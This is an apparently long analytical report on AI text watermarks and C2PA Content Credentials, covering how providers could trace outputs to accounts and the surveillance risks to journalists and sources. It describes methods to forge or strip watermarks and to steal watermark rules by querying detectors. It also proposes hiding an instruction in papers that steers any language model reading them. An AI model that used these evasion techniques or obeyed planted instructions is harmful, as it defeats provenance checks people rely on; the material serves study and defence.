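The 2023 figures measure how well AI text can be detected, which is easier than tracing it to an account. A paraphrase counted as caught if it matched any stored output closely enough to pass the threshold, even the wrong one. At that threshold, 1% of human writing also matched a stored output, so about the same share of threats written without AI would match some stranger's chat. An officer who compared the two texts would usually see the mistake, but only after reading part of that chat.

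The databases were also small compared with ChatGPT's likely output. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If each received ten replies a week, it would produce 15 million outputs in about twenty minutes. On the Wikipedia collection, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 80.4% as the database grew from one million to 15 million outputs.

Such a search works only if the provider keeps the text it generates for every user. Storage is not an obstacle, since Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's outputs would take about five terabytes a month, roughly the capacity of one portable hard disk. But Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) object in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking, that a full record could expose private conversations. Krishna and colleagues raise a related risk in their own proposal, since even a service that answers only yes or no lets outsiders probe every stored reply.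 A suspicious employer could submit invented sentences from a resignation letter, and a yes would suggest that someone had asked for a very similar letter.

The provider could throw away the names and keep only the vectors for detection. Tracing requires a link from each output to an account, which an ordinary chat history already contains.

### Whether providers can run the search

Pfefferkorn, a surveillance-law scholar, asked in 2025 whether OpenAI could find an account from a prompt or reply alone, how far back it could look and how much work the search would take. OpenAI has not published an answer, and neither Anthropic nor Google advertises such a search.

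The evidence that OpenAI can find an account from its prompts and replies is circumstantial. The 2025 warrant asked for an account that agents could describe only in that way, which Anti-Corruption Report calls a reverse search. OpenAI produced a spreadsheet in response, but nobody has disclosed its contents, and Red Hot Cyber reports that investigators identified the suspect from details he had told them in conversation.

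OpenAI also examines its users' activity without any legal demand. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company described requests from a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The person had wanted help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister and edits to status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI's security work evidently includes tracing suspicious content to a particular user. Searching for an exact 50-word passage is much simpler, and it would be surprising if a large provider that stores chats could not do it.

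### What the law and the providers allow

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) argues that the prompts and replies in a chat, like emails, are "contents of electronic communications" under the Stored Communications Act, the US federal law on messages that service providers hold. OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests fits this reading. US agencies need a warrant or its equivalent for the content of chats, but only a subpoena for other user data, such as a name, an email address or payment information. OpenAI may disclose data without either in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

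The mayor's threat falls between these categories. The police already have the content and want only a name, which they can get with a subpoena. But to find the name, the provider would have to search the content of other people's chats. OpenAI also requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the account. A long and distinctive passage might satisfy that requirement, since OpenAI complied with the 2025 warrant while the same wording was in force.

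Pfefferkorn thought that warrant was properly drawn because it sought the account that had received two specific, lengthy replies. She worries that later warrants could resemble the "reverse" warrants police have served on Google, which demand the identity of everyone who searched for a certain phrase or was in a certain place. The length of the text matters a lot, because a full page would match one user, but a warrant for every account that had received a particular sentence about abortion pills could reach thousands.

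OpenAI received 71 government demands for chatbot records in the second half of 2024, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 for the first half of 2026, about eleven times as many.

| Provider and period | Account data only | Chat content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
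| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests it received, covering 84 accounts. Anthropic did so for both of its content requests, covering eight accounts, and for 7 of its 20 requests for account data. These counts exclude US national security demands, which the companies may report only in broad ranges. They also do not separate requests that named an account from requests that began with a piece of text, so they cannot show how often anyone has traced a marked text to an account.

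Both companies tell users about a request for their data before disclosing it, unless the law forbids the notice or the circumstances are exceptional. The notice gives users a chance to object in court.

Private litigants have a harder time identifying an account. For civil subpoenas, OpenAI (2026) asks for something that identifies the account, such as an email address, and warns that it may be unable to find the account from a name, phone number or internet address alone.

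Chats have also reached court by simpler routes. Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, a reprint from the Washington Post, reports a dozen court cases in two years that cited chatbot transcripts, many of which came from the users' own devices. A federal judge in New York ruled in 2026 that the former head of a bankrupt financial company could not keep his AI chats from prosecutors, according to a Reuters report excerpted in beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026). Police who already have a suspect can search a laptop without a watermark or the provider's help.

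### Where the chain breaks

Deleting the chat is the simplest way to break the link between a mark and an account. OpenAI usually erases a chat 30 days after the user deletes it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to retain deleted ChatGPT conversations following court order* (2025). If someone wrote a threat with ChatGPT and deleted the chat that day, and the police came six weeks later, the text might still carry an intact watermark, but a search of stored chats would find nothing.

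US agencies can ask a provider to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a warrant. Anthropic defines such a request as one to preserve the data associated with an account, so these requests are of little use to police who have not yet identified the account.

A court can also stop the deletions. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to retain all ChatGPT user queries as possible evidence in the New York Times's copyright suit, according to *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025). VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that the order covered even deleted and "temporary" chats. The order therefore preserved millions of unrelated conversations that a criminal warrant might have reached.

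In November 2025 the same judge ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million anonymised logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports her view that OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk, given the protective order in the case. OpenAI publicly opposed the demand in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). Removing names from a log makes it harder to trace a text to an account, but people often identify themselves in what they type.

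Some business customers were exempt from the 2025 retention order. Under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, OpenAI does not keep an approved customer's prompts and replies, so it cannot search them. The customer may have its own logs, though, and Anthropic encourages governments to go to the customer first. Similarly, if a request came through an app that a developer built on Claude, Anthropic's records would lead to the developer's account, and only the developer would know which user had made the request.

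When a person runs an open model on their own computer, no provider keeps logs of its use. Krishna and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both list this as a limit on searching stored outputs. The police would have to find out whose computer it was and then examine it.

Editing a text can remove its watermark and can also stop it from matching the provider's stored outputs, but the watermark usually fails first. In the 2023 tests, heavy paraphrasing defeated watermark detection far more often than it defeated a search of stored outputs. Someone who rewrites a text until a detector finds nothing has therefore only made it harder for the police to tell which provider to ask. If they guess correctly, the original may still be in that provider's logs.

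Finally, the account may not contain a real name. A free account can hold little more than an email address, and a user who hides their internet address leaves little else to trace them by. That could change as providers verify more identities. VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* reports that, since July 8, 2026, Anthropic's consumer policy has allowed it to ask some users for a government identity document and a photograph.

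### What a detector learns about the person checking

A hosted detector must receive the text or picture it tests, so the company running it learns what someone is checking and often who they are.

Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The site accepts pictures, video and audio. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that Google deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a "media signature", a fingerprint of the file, for 24 hours. Users have to sign in. If Google stores the fingerprint with the user's account, someone who obtained those records within a day could find out who had checked a particular picture.

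Journalists who used the detector before it opened to the public gave Google more information about themselves. Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* asked for their name, region and news outlet.

People can also check files in the Gemini app, which allows about ten images, ten videos and ten audio clips in 24 hours, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. These checks happen in a Gemini conversation, so the separate site's deletion rule may not cover them.

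OpenAI says it does not train on files submitted to its public checking tool or its developer service, and does not store them "unless legally required". The 2025 retention order shows how wide that exception can become. Developers need an API key to use the service, which ties each check to a customer. Zero Data Retention does not cover these checks, even for customers who have it, although OpenAI's help page says that it does not normally store the files.

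Less is known about the text detectors. Organisations have to apply to use Anthropic's or OpenAI's, so each company knows which organisations use its detector. Anthropic's support page gives no retention period for the texts that users submit.

The risk is greatest when the person checking has a source to protect. A newspaper that tests a leaked memo for Claude's watermark sends the memo to Anthropic, whose logs may include the conversation that produced it. There is no evidence that Anthropic compares detector queries with its stored chats, but it would have the data to do so, and a court could demand both sets of records. In 2017, The Intercept showed a leaked report to the US government to authenticate it, which helped the FBI find the source, Reality Winner.

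Sending only an excerpt would not protect the source, because a watermark check needs at least 150 words or so to be of much use, while a search of the logs needs only about 50.

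## What signed file metadata reveals about its maker

Anyone who has a file, including someone trying to find out who made it, can read its Content Credentials without a secret key. Depending on the tool, the credentials may include the maker's name, the device they used, and the time and place.

### The manifest and its signature

A phone or program that supports the standard from C2PA, a coalition of companies, attaches a *manifest* to the files it saves. The coalition's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, divides a manifest into three parts. *Assertions* are statements about the file, such as when a camera took the picture or whether someone cropped it. The *claim* lists the assertions with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of each. One assertion holds a hash of the picture itself. The *claim signature* is a digital signature of the claim, made with a private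 key.

Suppose a phone signs a photograph of a flooded street, and someone later paints out a police car. A checking program recomputes the picture's hash and reports that it doesn't match the one recorded in the manifest. The editor could write the new hash into the manifest, but that would invalidate the signature, and only the holder of the private key could make a new one.

Checking the signature requires the matching public key, which comes with the file in an X.509 certificate, the type websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Publishing this key doesn't help forgers, but publishing the key to most watermarks would.

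The certificate names its holder and carries the signature of the authority that issued it. The checking program looks for that authority on a trust list that C2PA maintains. If the certificate has since expired, a signed timestamp shows whether it was valid when the phone used it. A manifest that passes every test proves which product signed the file and that nobody has altered the file since, but C2PA warns that it does not prove the picture is true.

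When a program edits a signed file, it can add its own manifest and keep the earlier ones, so a photograph that passes through three programs may carry a record from each.

### How a name gets into the file

The signer is normally a product, such as a camera app. Earlier versions of the C2PA standard also allowed statements about "identified humans", but version 2.0 removed them in January 2024. According to *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 review by the US research group World Privacy Forum, the drafters wanted to separate how someone made a file from who made it.

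A month later, the new Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) began writing a separate specification for names. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* now directs anyone who wants to name a person or organisation to CAWG's extension.

The extension adds an *identity assertion* to the manifest. It lists hashes of other assertions, and the named person signs that list with their own credential. This ties the name to one file, so nobody can copy it into another. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* calls the link "non-repudiable", which means the person cannot credibly deny having made it. That helps a photographer who wants credit but hurts a source who attached their name by accident.

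An intermediary can also supply the maker's name. It checks the person's identity with social media sites or verification companies, then issues a new credential for each file. The specification accepts driving licences, professional memberships, social media accounts and crypto wallets as evidence of identity.

### What can identify a person

World Privacy Forum lists many kinds of data that tools can write into a manifest. Several of them can identify someone without a name.

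| Data in the manifest | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Name, social media account or wallet address | The person, directly |
| Certificate and tool name | Which product signed the file, and sometimes which device |
| Date and time | When the person was at the scene or working on the file |
| Latitude, longitude and altitude | Where they were standing |
| Camera and lens model | What equipment they own |
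| Editing history | Which programs and AI tools they used, and in what order |

Ordinary photographs already contain much of this information. In 2012, metadata in a photograph published by the magazine *Vice* revealed that the fugitive software founder John McAfee was in Guatemala. A signature makes such details much harder to dispute.

C2PA's designers want Content Credentials to survive on platforms that strip metadata, so a company can store the manifest in an outside repository and put a watermark in the picture that points to it. Someone who takes a screenshot to remove the metadata may therefore still keep the watermark. World Privacy Forum found few such repositories when it finished its research in mid-2025.

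Tools can also put more data in signed files than their users realise. In *Content Credentials leaks EXIF data compromising user privacy* (2024), a post on Adobe's forum, a photographer described extracting the preview image from a photo exported with credentials and finding hundreds of lines of camera data, including the time and date. Adobe's *Content Credentials overview*, updated in August 2026, tells users that credentials include details about the creator, but readers might not expect a second set of data inside the preview.

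### The WITNESS scenarios

WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people document abuses on video, launched *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* on July 8, 2026. The report describes seven scenarios in which someone uses credentials against the people who make or check content. About thirty experts reviewed it, according to WITNESS (2026). Its lead author, Jacobo Castellanos, also co-chairs C2PA's task force on threats and harms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jacobo Castellanos*. Because the scenarios are fictional, they can show how an exposure would happen but not how often it does.

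Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes the case of a documentary filmmaker whose distributors require software that supports C2PA. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software uses the CAWG extension to attach her account details to every file she exports. She could turn this off in an advanced settings panel, but she has never opened it.

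For most of a year this does no harm, because her name belongs on her documentary. Then she films managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition. She exports the clip and sends it anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, but the file contains her name. If the organisation posts the original file, the employer can read the name with an ordinary checking tool. A website that strips metadata would hide the name from the public, but the organisation would still have it.

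In this story, the software works as its makers intended, and nobody breaks cryptography or demands records. A different default setting or a warning at export would have protected her.

The second case is harder to prevent. An organisation that documents war crimes keeps its own name and its staff's names out of its footage from a conflict zone, but every clip still carries the signature of the tool that made it. In safer countries, the organisation uses the same tool and signs its work by name to give it credibility with tribunals. A hostile state can search an index of published manifests for that tool and find dozens of files under the organisation's name. Because the state already knows that the organisation works in the conflict zone, it can infer that the organisation probably made the anonymous clips too.

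The anonymity set here is everyone who could have used that tool in that place at that time. Suppose 5,000 people use the tool worldwide, but only 30 were in the conflict zone that month, and 25 of them worked for the organisation. If all 30 were equally likely to have filmed a clip, the state could infer, with odds of five to one, that someone from the organisation filmed it. A clip from a popular phone would leave a far larger group of suspects.

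In similar scenarios, a government uses an anti-disinformation law to trace a reporter through her editing tools, a local newsroom's credentials reveal its part in an investigation it published through a foreign partner, and an anonymous video producer is identified. *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights* (Phillips, 2026) describes a scenario in which someone is refused a job for checking content the government disliked.

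WITNESS also warns that records that look harmless individually can be revealing in combination. Someone who collected the times, places and device details from months of an activist photographer's published work could map the photographer's movements, even if no single file was sensitive. Removing the location from one dangerous photograph would not prevent this if the photographer's other pictures followed a regular pattern.

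### Records left by signing and checking

Software that signs a file may contact outside servers, one for a time-stamp, another to check the certificate and a third to store the manifest. WITNESS found that each contact can create a record linking the creator's device, location and time to that file.

Under the usual time-stamping protocol, the software sends the time-stamping service a hash, so the service never sees the picture. The service returns a signed token with a serial number and the time, and the software puts the token in the manifest. Someone who later obtained both the published picture and the service's logs could match the token to the internet address that requested it, much as a watermark could be matched to a provider's chat logs.

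Checking a signed file can also leave a record. Some programs contact the certificate authority to see whether it has cancelled the certificate, and others request the manifest from a repository. Either server can log the user's IP address and the time. According to WITNESS, the C2PA specifications don't require tools to tell people about these requests or let them refuse.

How much a certificate query reveals depends on how many files share the certificate. The authority learns very little if a million phones use the same one, but if the certificate belongs to a single photograph, the authority learns that someone at a certain address looked at that photograph. A program that keeps its own copy of the trust list and works offline avoids the problem, but it might accept a certificate that the authority has since cancelled.

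### Leaving names out and redaction

Leaving out the identity assertion would have protected the filmmaker, and she would have lost only a public credit she did not want for that clip. It would not have helped the war-crimes organisation, which had already left its name out and was found through its tool.

Removing all the credentials would also hide the tool, but it would remove the proof that the footage is genuine. That loss could matter more as the standard spreads. Google wants people to sort media by whether it comes with proof of how it was made. The World Privacy Forum found that missing metadata can count against a file under C2PA's trust model. C2PA tells readers not to dismiss such files, because some people have good reasons to avoid its tools.

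A program can redact selected assertions after signing by deleting them and adding a new manifest that records the deletion. The original claim still contains the deleted assertions' hashes, so its signature remains valid. The press freedom organisation could use redaction to remove the filmmaker's name before publishing her clip and keep the proof that nobody had altered the footage.

Redaction cannot remove everything from a file's signed metadata. The World Privacy Forum notes that the standard protects some assertions from deletion, and the tool's signature has to stay because the proof depends on it. C2PA also acknowledges that if a repository kept an earlier version of the manifest, someone could read the deleted information there.

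### Shared, pseudonymous and one-time certificates

An agency could give all its photographers the same certificate and private key. Viewers would learn that a picture came from the agency but not who took it, and the agency might not know either if it kept no other records. But if only three of its photographers were in the country where a picture was taken, the certificate would narrow the search to three people. If any photographer lost the key, the agency would have to cancel everyone's certificate.

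Pseudonymous certificates suit someone who wants to build a reputation without revealing their name. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, a March 2026 post comparing privacy methods, Paquin gives the example of an artist like Banksy, who issues their own certificate and uses it on every work to show that the same person made them all. No outside authority vouches for the certificate, so viewers have to get it from another source, such as the artist's website. The certificate also permanently links the works, so uploading one under the artist's real name would reveal who made all of them.

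One-time certificates prevent viewers from connecting two pictures through a shared certificate, because the software uses each certificate for only one file.

Google adopted this method for its 2025 phone, the Pixel 10, whose camera app signs every JPEG photograph it takes. Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the phone's security chip proves to Google, without a user account, that the device and app are genuine. Google says it does not log internet addresses that could connect a certificate to a user. The phone also makes its own time-stamps, using a clock that its owner cannot change, so it need not contact a time-stamping service.

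If ten million phones each took ten pictures a day, giving every picture its own certificate would mean issuing more than 1,100 certificates a second. Users must also trust the issuer. Paquin points out that an issuer can always recognise a certificate it created, whereas Lynch and Hanna say that not even Google could link a user's images. Google's claim depends on it keeping no records that connect certificates to phones, which outsiders cannot confirm from a photograph.

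A one-time certificate does not hide the camera model, the time or anything else the manifest records. A checker can also see what kind of product signed the file, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* says the certificate states the product's security level. Thousands of people in a large city may own a Pixel 10, but the camera model could identify the maker in a village where only one person has that phone.

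Samsung added credentials to the Galaxy S25 in early 2025, but only for pictures edited with AI. PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025) criticised this because genuine photographs got no proof of authenticity. SamMobile (2025) reported that Samsung later extended the feature to its other phones and tablets running Android 15 and One UI 7, and that the credentials list the device, the date and time, and the AI edits. Limiting credentials to AI edits exposes information about fewer photographs, but someone who uses AI to blur a bystander's face could end up with a more detailed record than someone who leaves the face visible.

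### Signatures that hide the signer

Two newer methods would also prevent the issuer from recognising the signer. The first uses BBS signatures, which internet standards bodies are still working on. Suppose a news agency signs a credential that lists a photographer's name, country and employer. For each picture, the photographer derives a new proof that reveals only the employer. Viewers can confirm that the agency vouched for the photographer, but neither they nor the agency can tell which photographer made the proof or whether two proofs came from the same person.

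C2PA does not support BBS signatures for its main claim signature. A photographer could use one in an identity assertion, but Paquin warns that the ordinary X.509 signature on the manifest could still reveal who they are.

The second method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that data meets certain conditions without revealing the data. The photographer signs the picture as usual, and a program then replaces the signature and certificate with a proof. The proof confirms that nobody has modified the picture, that the certificate was valid and that the issuer belongs to a trusted group. It does not reveal the certificate's serial number or the signer's public key.

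Such a proof could help the war-crimes organisation by showing that some trusted product signed its footage, without revealing which one. The anonymity set would grow from the 30 people with its tool to everyone nearby who used a trusted product, but only if the program also removed the tool's name from the rest of the manifest.

Paquin has built prototypes of both methods. The zero-knowledge version works with existing signing keys, but current checking programs cannot read its output and so would not mark the file as trusted. Hiding the signer also makes abuse harder to investigate. If someone extracted a camera's private key and signed a thousand fakes, investigators could not tell from the proofs that the same key signed them all.

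### C2PA's assessment and its critics

C2PA identified most of these dangers itself. Its harms assessment warns that tools may add sensitive information automatically, that redacted data may remain accessible, and that states may use the system for surveillance, including by passing laws. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* gives the danger of C2PA data being combined with other sources to target people four "high" ratings and one "moderate". C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* also lists the use of manifest repositories to track content and restrict political speech as a danger.

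The coalition replies that the standard is voluntary and includes privacy features, and that it advises tool makers in its design guidance to get the creator's consent before collecting data. It says companies building the tools will have to deal with some harms based on their own users and circumstances.

The critics doubt that guidance is enough. World Privacy Forum says that an implementation could override C2PA's privacy recommendations, and it quotes the coalition's warning that "specification-compliant tools may sell information to third-parties". WITNESS objects that the specifications do not require tools to disclose the server records that signing and checking create. Under a voluntary standard, the manufacturer also makes the first choice. Google decided that Pixel's camera app would sign every JPEG, and the maker of the filmmaker's software chose its default.

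The critics have the stronger argument where ordinary users are concerned, because the filmmaker's software could follow the specification and still expose her. C2PA already runs a conformance programme, with two levels of security requirements, for products that want trusted certificates. It could also require these products to leave names out until the user chooses to include them for a particular file.

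A community newsroom might prefer to build its own tool and decide what each file reveals, but C2PA acknowledges that this has become harder. Since version 2.0, a signer needs a certificate that traces back to the trust list, which small organisations may find difficult to get. The change that removed people's names from the core standard therefore left some of the groups most at risk more dependent on other companies' defaults.

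WITNESS wants firm limits on how anyone may use the system, and oversight to enforce them, in place before harm occurs. Castellanos called new forms of governance possibly "the most impactful lever we have". Better tools could not prevent one misuse that WITNESS describes, a law requiring journalists to register their identity with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. The standard could support such a law unchanged, and the files would not show whether journalists had been forced to include their names or had chosen to.

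## Secret keys and checking by the provider alone

Anyone can check the signature on a photograph's Content Credentials, because the signer keeps one key private and publishes another for checking. A text watermark usually has a single key, called a symmetric key, which the provider uses both to choose the words and to look for the mark later. Anyone else therefore has to ask the provider whether a text is marked.

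### Why the detection key can also forge

Under Gumbel-max, the detector uses the key to recompute the score r of each word in a finished text. A forger with the key could look up r before choosing each word. She could write a letter without AI, thinking of two equally suitable words at each point and keeping the one with the higher r. Each choice would add 1.5 points to the detection score on average, so a 400-token letter would score about 600, above even the strict threshold of 486 from Dao and colleagues' correction. The detector would then report with great confidence that an AI had written the letter.

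Someone who wanted to hide AI use could instead swap high-scoring words for lower-scoring synonyms until the total fell to about 400.

Fu, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting dilemma in *DHMARK*. If the key stays secret, a court or a journalist has to trust the provider's answer and may have to reveal the text to get it, but releasing the key helps forgers and evaders. Fu, Qian and colleagues accept secrecy for a platform that moderates its own content but think it is poorly suited to public accountability.

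### What the asker sends and gets back

Anyone who wants a text checked has to send the provider the whole passage, because each word's score depends on the words before it. As with any hosted detector, the provider usually learns who is checking which text.

The provider can reply with a yes or no, a numerical score, or a score for each word. With a yes or no, a 400-token essay that scored 449 gets the same answer as one that scored 600, although the first barely passes a 1% threshold. A numerical score lets the asker work out how unlikely the result would be by chance. Scores for each word would also show where the mark is, which would help with an essay that contains one pasted paragraph.

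More detailed answers from a detector reveal more about the key. Someone who receives total scores can submit a passage twice, changing only the last word, and the difference in scores shows which of the two words scores higher under the key. Yes-or-no answers reveal the same thing more slowly, if the attacker first finds a passage so close to the threshold that changing one word changes the verdict.

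*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a detector's per-word answers help a forger who doesn't have the key. It studied KGW-type watermarks, whose detectors count the words that the key favours, called green words. The rest are called red. The forger had a small open model propose each word, asked the detector for the word's colour, and took the model's second choice if the word was red.

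This took an average of 1.5 questions per token, or about 450 for a 300-token text. About 225 of the 300 tokens were green, and roughly 188 are enough to pass a test with a false positive rate of one in 100,000. All 1,000 forged texts passed, and they were only slightly less fluent than ordinary marked text by one standard measure.

A provider that gives detailed answers therefore needs to limit how many it gives. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, suggests charging for each query, which would cost an honest user little but someone making hundreds of queries much more.

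### How much secrecy protects the mark

Keeping the detection key secret does little to stop people from removing a watermark, because they can have another model rewrite the text. When Luan and colleagues did this with GPT-5.6 Luna, none of the watermarks they tested remained reliably detectable. Without the key, people can't check whether the rewriting worked, but they can rewrite the text again if they are unsure.

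Forgery is harder without the key, though a forger may not need all of it. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) presented the first automated method for learning a secret watermark's rules from a model's outputs, and used what it learned to forge and remove marks. The method works because a large body of marked text reveals which words a key favours, the same weakness that let outsiders tell KGW users apart. The paper concluded that the schemes of the time were more vulnerable than researchers had thought. Srinivasan similarly argued that secrecy may bring limited benefits because marked content leaks information.

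*MarkSec* (2026) later compared removal attacks that use stolen rules with ordinary rewriting on four settings of KGW. One rule-based attack was often nearly as good as the best rewriting methods at defeating the detector, but fewer of its texts did so while keeping acceptable quality. Stolen rules therefore seem to help little with removing a mark. They matter more for forgery, which ordinary rewriting cannot achieve.

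A thief can learn the rules more easily when fewer preceding tokens affect each score. With one preceding token and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000 contexts to learn, and the common ones recur often. SynthID-Text's published settings use four preceding tokens, which with the same vocabulary gives about 6 × 10^18 possible contexts, most of which a thief would never see twice. The results for KGW therefore do not show that anyone could steal the marks in Claude's or Gemini's text as easily. However, a longer context makes the mark easier to damage by editing.

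A malicious person could also mislead people without forging a watermark, by asking Claude to rewrite a rival's letter and circulating the new version under the rival's name. The watermark would be genuine even though the rival had never used Claude.

### Refusing mass checks

A provider that holds the only key can refuse an employer who wants to test every email its staff send, or a government that wants to test every post on a forum. This seems to me the best argument for secrecy, because nobody can take back a key once it is public. But secrecy protects people only from outsiders. The provider can still scan whatever it likes, and a court or a new owner could change its policy.

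If the provider refuses to check the emails, the employer can still run a style classifier on them, so staff who wrote their own may face a worse test than the one the provider withheld.

Secrecy also keeps the false positive rate meaningful. Luan and colleagues point out that the rate applies only to unmarked text chosen without using the key or the detector. If anyone could run the detector, an opponent could test 100,000 passages from a politician's old speeches at a 1% false positive rate, find about 1,000 that are flagged as marked by chance and publish those. While the key stays secret, only the provider can run such a search.

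### The provider as judge of its own product

Luan and colleagues note that people ask a detection service about content its operator may prefer not to acknowledge. Suppose a fraud victim sues a provider because its chatbot wrote the fake prospectus that deceived her. The provider tests the prospectus and reports no watermark. The court could not tell whether the provider ran the test honestly or got that result by using a different key.

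Providers also have a legitimate interest in negative results. One use of a watermark that Zhao and colleagues list is showing that a model did not write a harmful text. But a provider will find it hard to convince anyone of this if nobody else can check its test.

The secret key can help a dishonest company in other ways. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that a provider could use its watermark to recognise its own answers in public rankings where users compare models blind, and vote for them. They also describe an owner who falsifies a key to support a claim that someone stole its model.

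A person accused because of a watermark may be unable to check the evidence, even if the provider is honest. A student whose essay tests positive might want to run her older essays through the same detector. If the provider's key happened to favour her usual phrases, the detector would probably flag those essays too. Only approved organisations can use the text detectors, so her university might be able to run this check, but she could not.

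A negative result is evidence about only one company's watermark. Srinivasan explains that each developer can detect only its own watermark, so a thorough check requires trying every detector, and even then the text may have come from a model that none of them covers. Each additional detector also raises the chance of a false positive, just as each additional per-user key does.

He proposes a trusted organisation, like the body that coordinates internet domain names, to keep a register of watermarks and detection services. The organisation could also take over the detector of a company that closed, because that company's text would still be in circulation.

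### Commercial reasons to withhold a detector

Liu and colleagues argue that a provider gains little from marking text to prevent misuse. Customers who dislike the label can switch to a model that doesn't mark its text, while the benefits go mostly to teachers, readers and platforms. They wrote in 2025, before the AI Act's marking duty took effect.

Customers in the EU now gain less by switching providers, because all three large ones mark text there. I think the argument about losing customers now applies to the detectors. A mark that few people can check will drive away few customers, so a provider that has to mark its text has a reason to limit who can use the detector.

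Providers can also give respectable reasons for limiting access. Liu and colleagues accept that a fully public detector would invite probing and forgery. They add that restricting access to chosen institutions requires expensive infrastructure and raises questions about fairness and competition law. Outsiders cannot tell whether a provider is refusing access to protect users or to protect sales.

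The provider can use the detector without any of these difficulties. Liu and colleagues suggest that a provider use it to filter its own output from the text it collects for training, because models trained on synthetic text can deteriorate. This would work even if nobody outside the company ran the detector.

An alternative is to give the secret to whoever needs to check for the mark. A conference could hide an instruction in the papers it sends to reviewers, telling any language model that reads them to write in a detectable pattern. If a reviewer pasted a paper into a chatbot, the review would carry a mark that only the organisers knew how to find. The organisers would need no help from the chatbot's provider and would learn nothing about anyone's other writing. But the method fails if the reviewer notices the instruction or the chatbot ignores it.

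### Proving that the detector ran honestly

*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) keeps the provider's key secret but requires the provider to prove its detection results. Before marking any text, the provider publishes a commitment, a hash of the key that does not reveal it. When the provider tests a text, it produces a zero-knowledge proof that the result follows from that text and the committed key.

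For every token, the proof shows that the provider hashed the key with the preceding tokens, compared the result with a fixed cut-off and updated the count correctly. The person checking sees the final count and can work out whether it is high enough for a text of that length. If the provider in the fraud case had secretly switched keys, its proof would fail.

On the server that Duan and colleagues used, generating a proof for a 2,000-token text took about 30 seconds with KGW and 175 seconds with SynthID-Text. For a 200-token text marked with SynthID-Text, it took about 32 seconds. Checking a proof never took more than two seconds. That is quick enough for a lawsuit, but a platform that wanted proofs for a million 200-token SynthID-Text texts a day would need about 370 servers.

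The provider would also have to change how it marks text. Some functions that watermarks ordinarily use are very slow to prove, so PVMark replaces them in both the generator and the detector. A provider that adopted PVMark could not use it to prove anything about text marked before then.

PVMark removes the need to trust the provider's calculation, but the provider still sees the text and can refuse to test it. The proof also treats the text as public, so anyone who checks the proof sees the text too. A valid proof does not show that the committed key has a low false positive rate on real writing, and the accused student would still need the provider's cooperation to test her old essays. PVMark is a research prototype, and none of the three large providers has announced that it uses such proofs.

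### Marks that only named detectors can read

*Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for a provider to choose who can detect its mark without sharing its own key. A fact-checking group and a university, for example, would each create a pair of keys and give the provider the public key. The software writes a few words, signs them so that only those two organizations can verify the signature, and hides the signature in the text that follows.

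The scheme hides a signature in the text one bit at a time. The software drafts the next few words and computes a hash that is either 0 or 1. If the hash does not match the next bit of the signature, the software drafts the words again. A named detector recomputes the hashes, reassembles the signature and verifies it with its own private key.

The university could not use its key to forge a text that the fact-checkers would accept. But the named detectors can work together to produce text that looks marked to an outsider, even one who has their private keys. Since the detectors might have made a text themselves, none of them can prove to an outsider that the provider's model wrote it.

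Huang and colleagues want this property because it lets a user deny having used the model even after a detector's key leaks. I doubt it would help much against a police force that seized the key from a fact-checking group. The police could be fairly sure that the group had not fabricated an anonymous pamphlet, even if they could not prove it in court. In a university's disciplinary hearing, deniability is a drawback, since the university might be certain of its result but unable to prove it to the student.

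An optional version lets the provider publish a proof that its model wrote a text. Huang and colleagues suggest using it to claim copyright. It would also let the provider decide whether the user can plausibly deny that the model wrote the text.

In tests on three small open models, generating text with the mark took about twice as long as generating it without. Each bit took up three to five words, so a 256-bit signature would need roughly 800 to 1,300 unedited words, which is too long for a one-page memo. The provider also has to name the detectors when the model writes the text, so a newspaper that became a detector later could not check older text. Users would have to trust the provider's choice of detectors and each detector's ability to keep its key safe. No large provider has announced that it uses this method.

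### Checking a text without showing it

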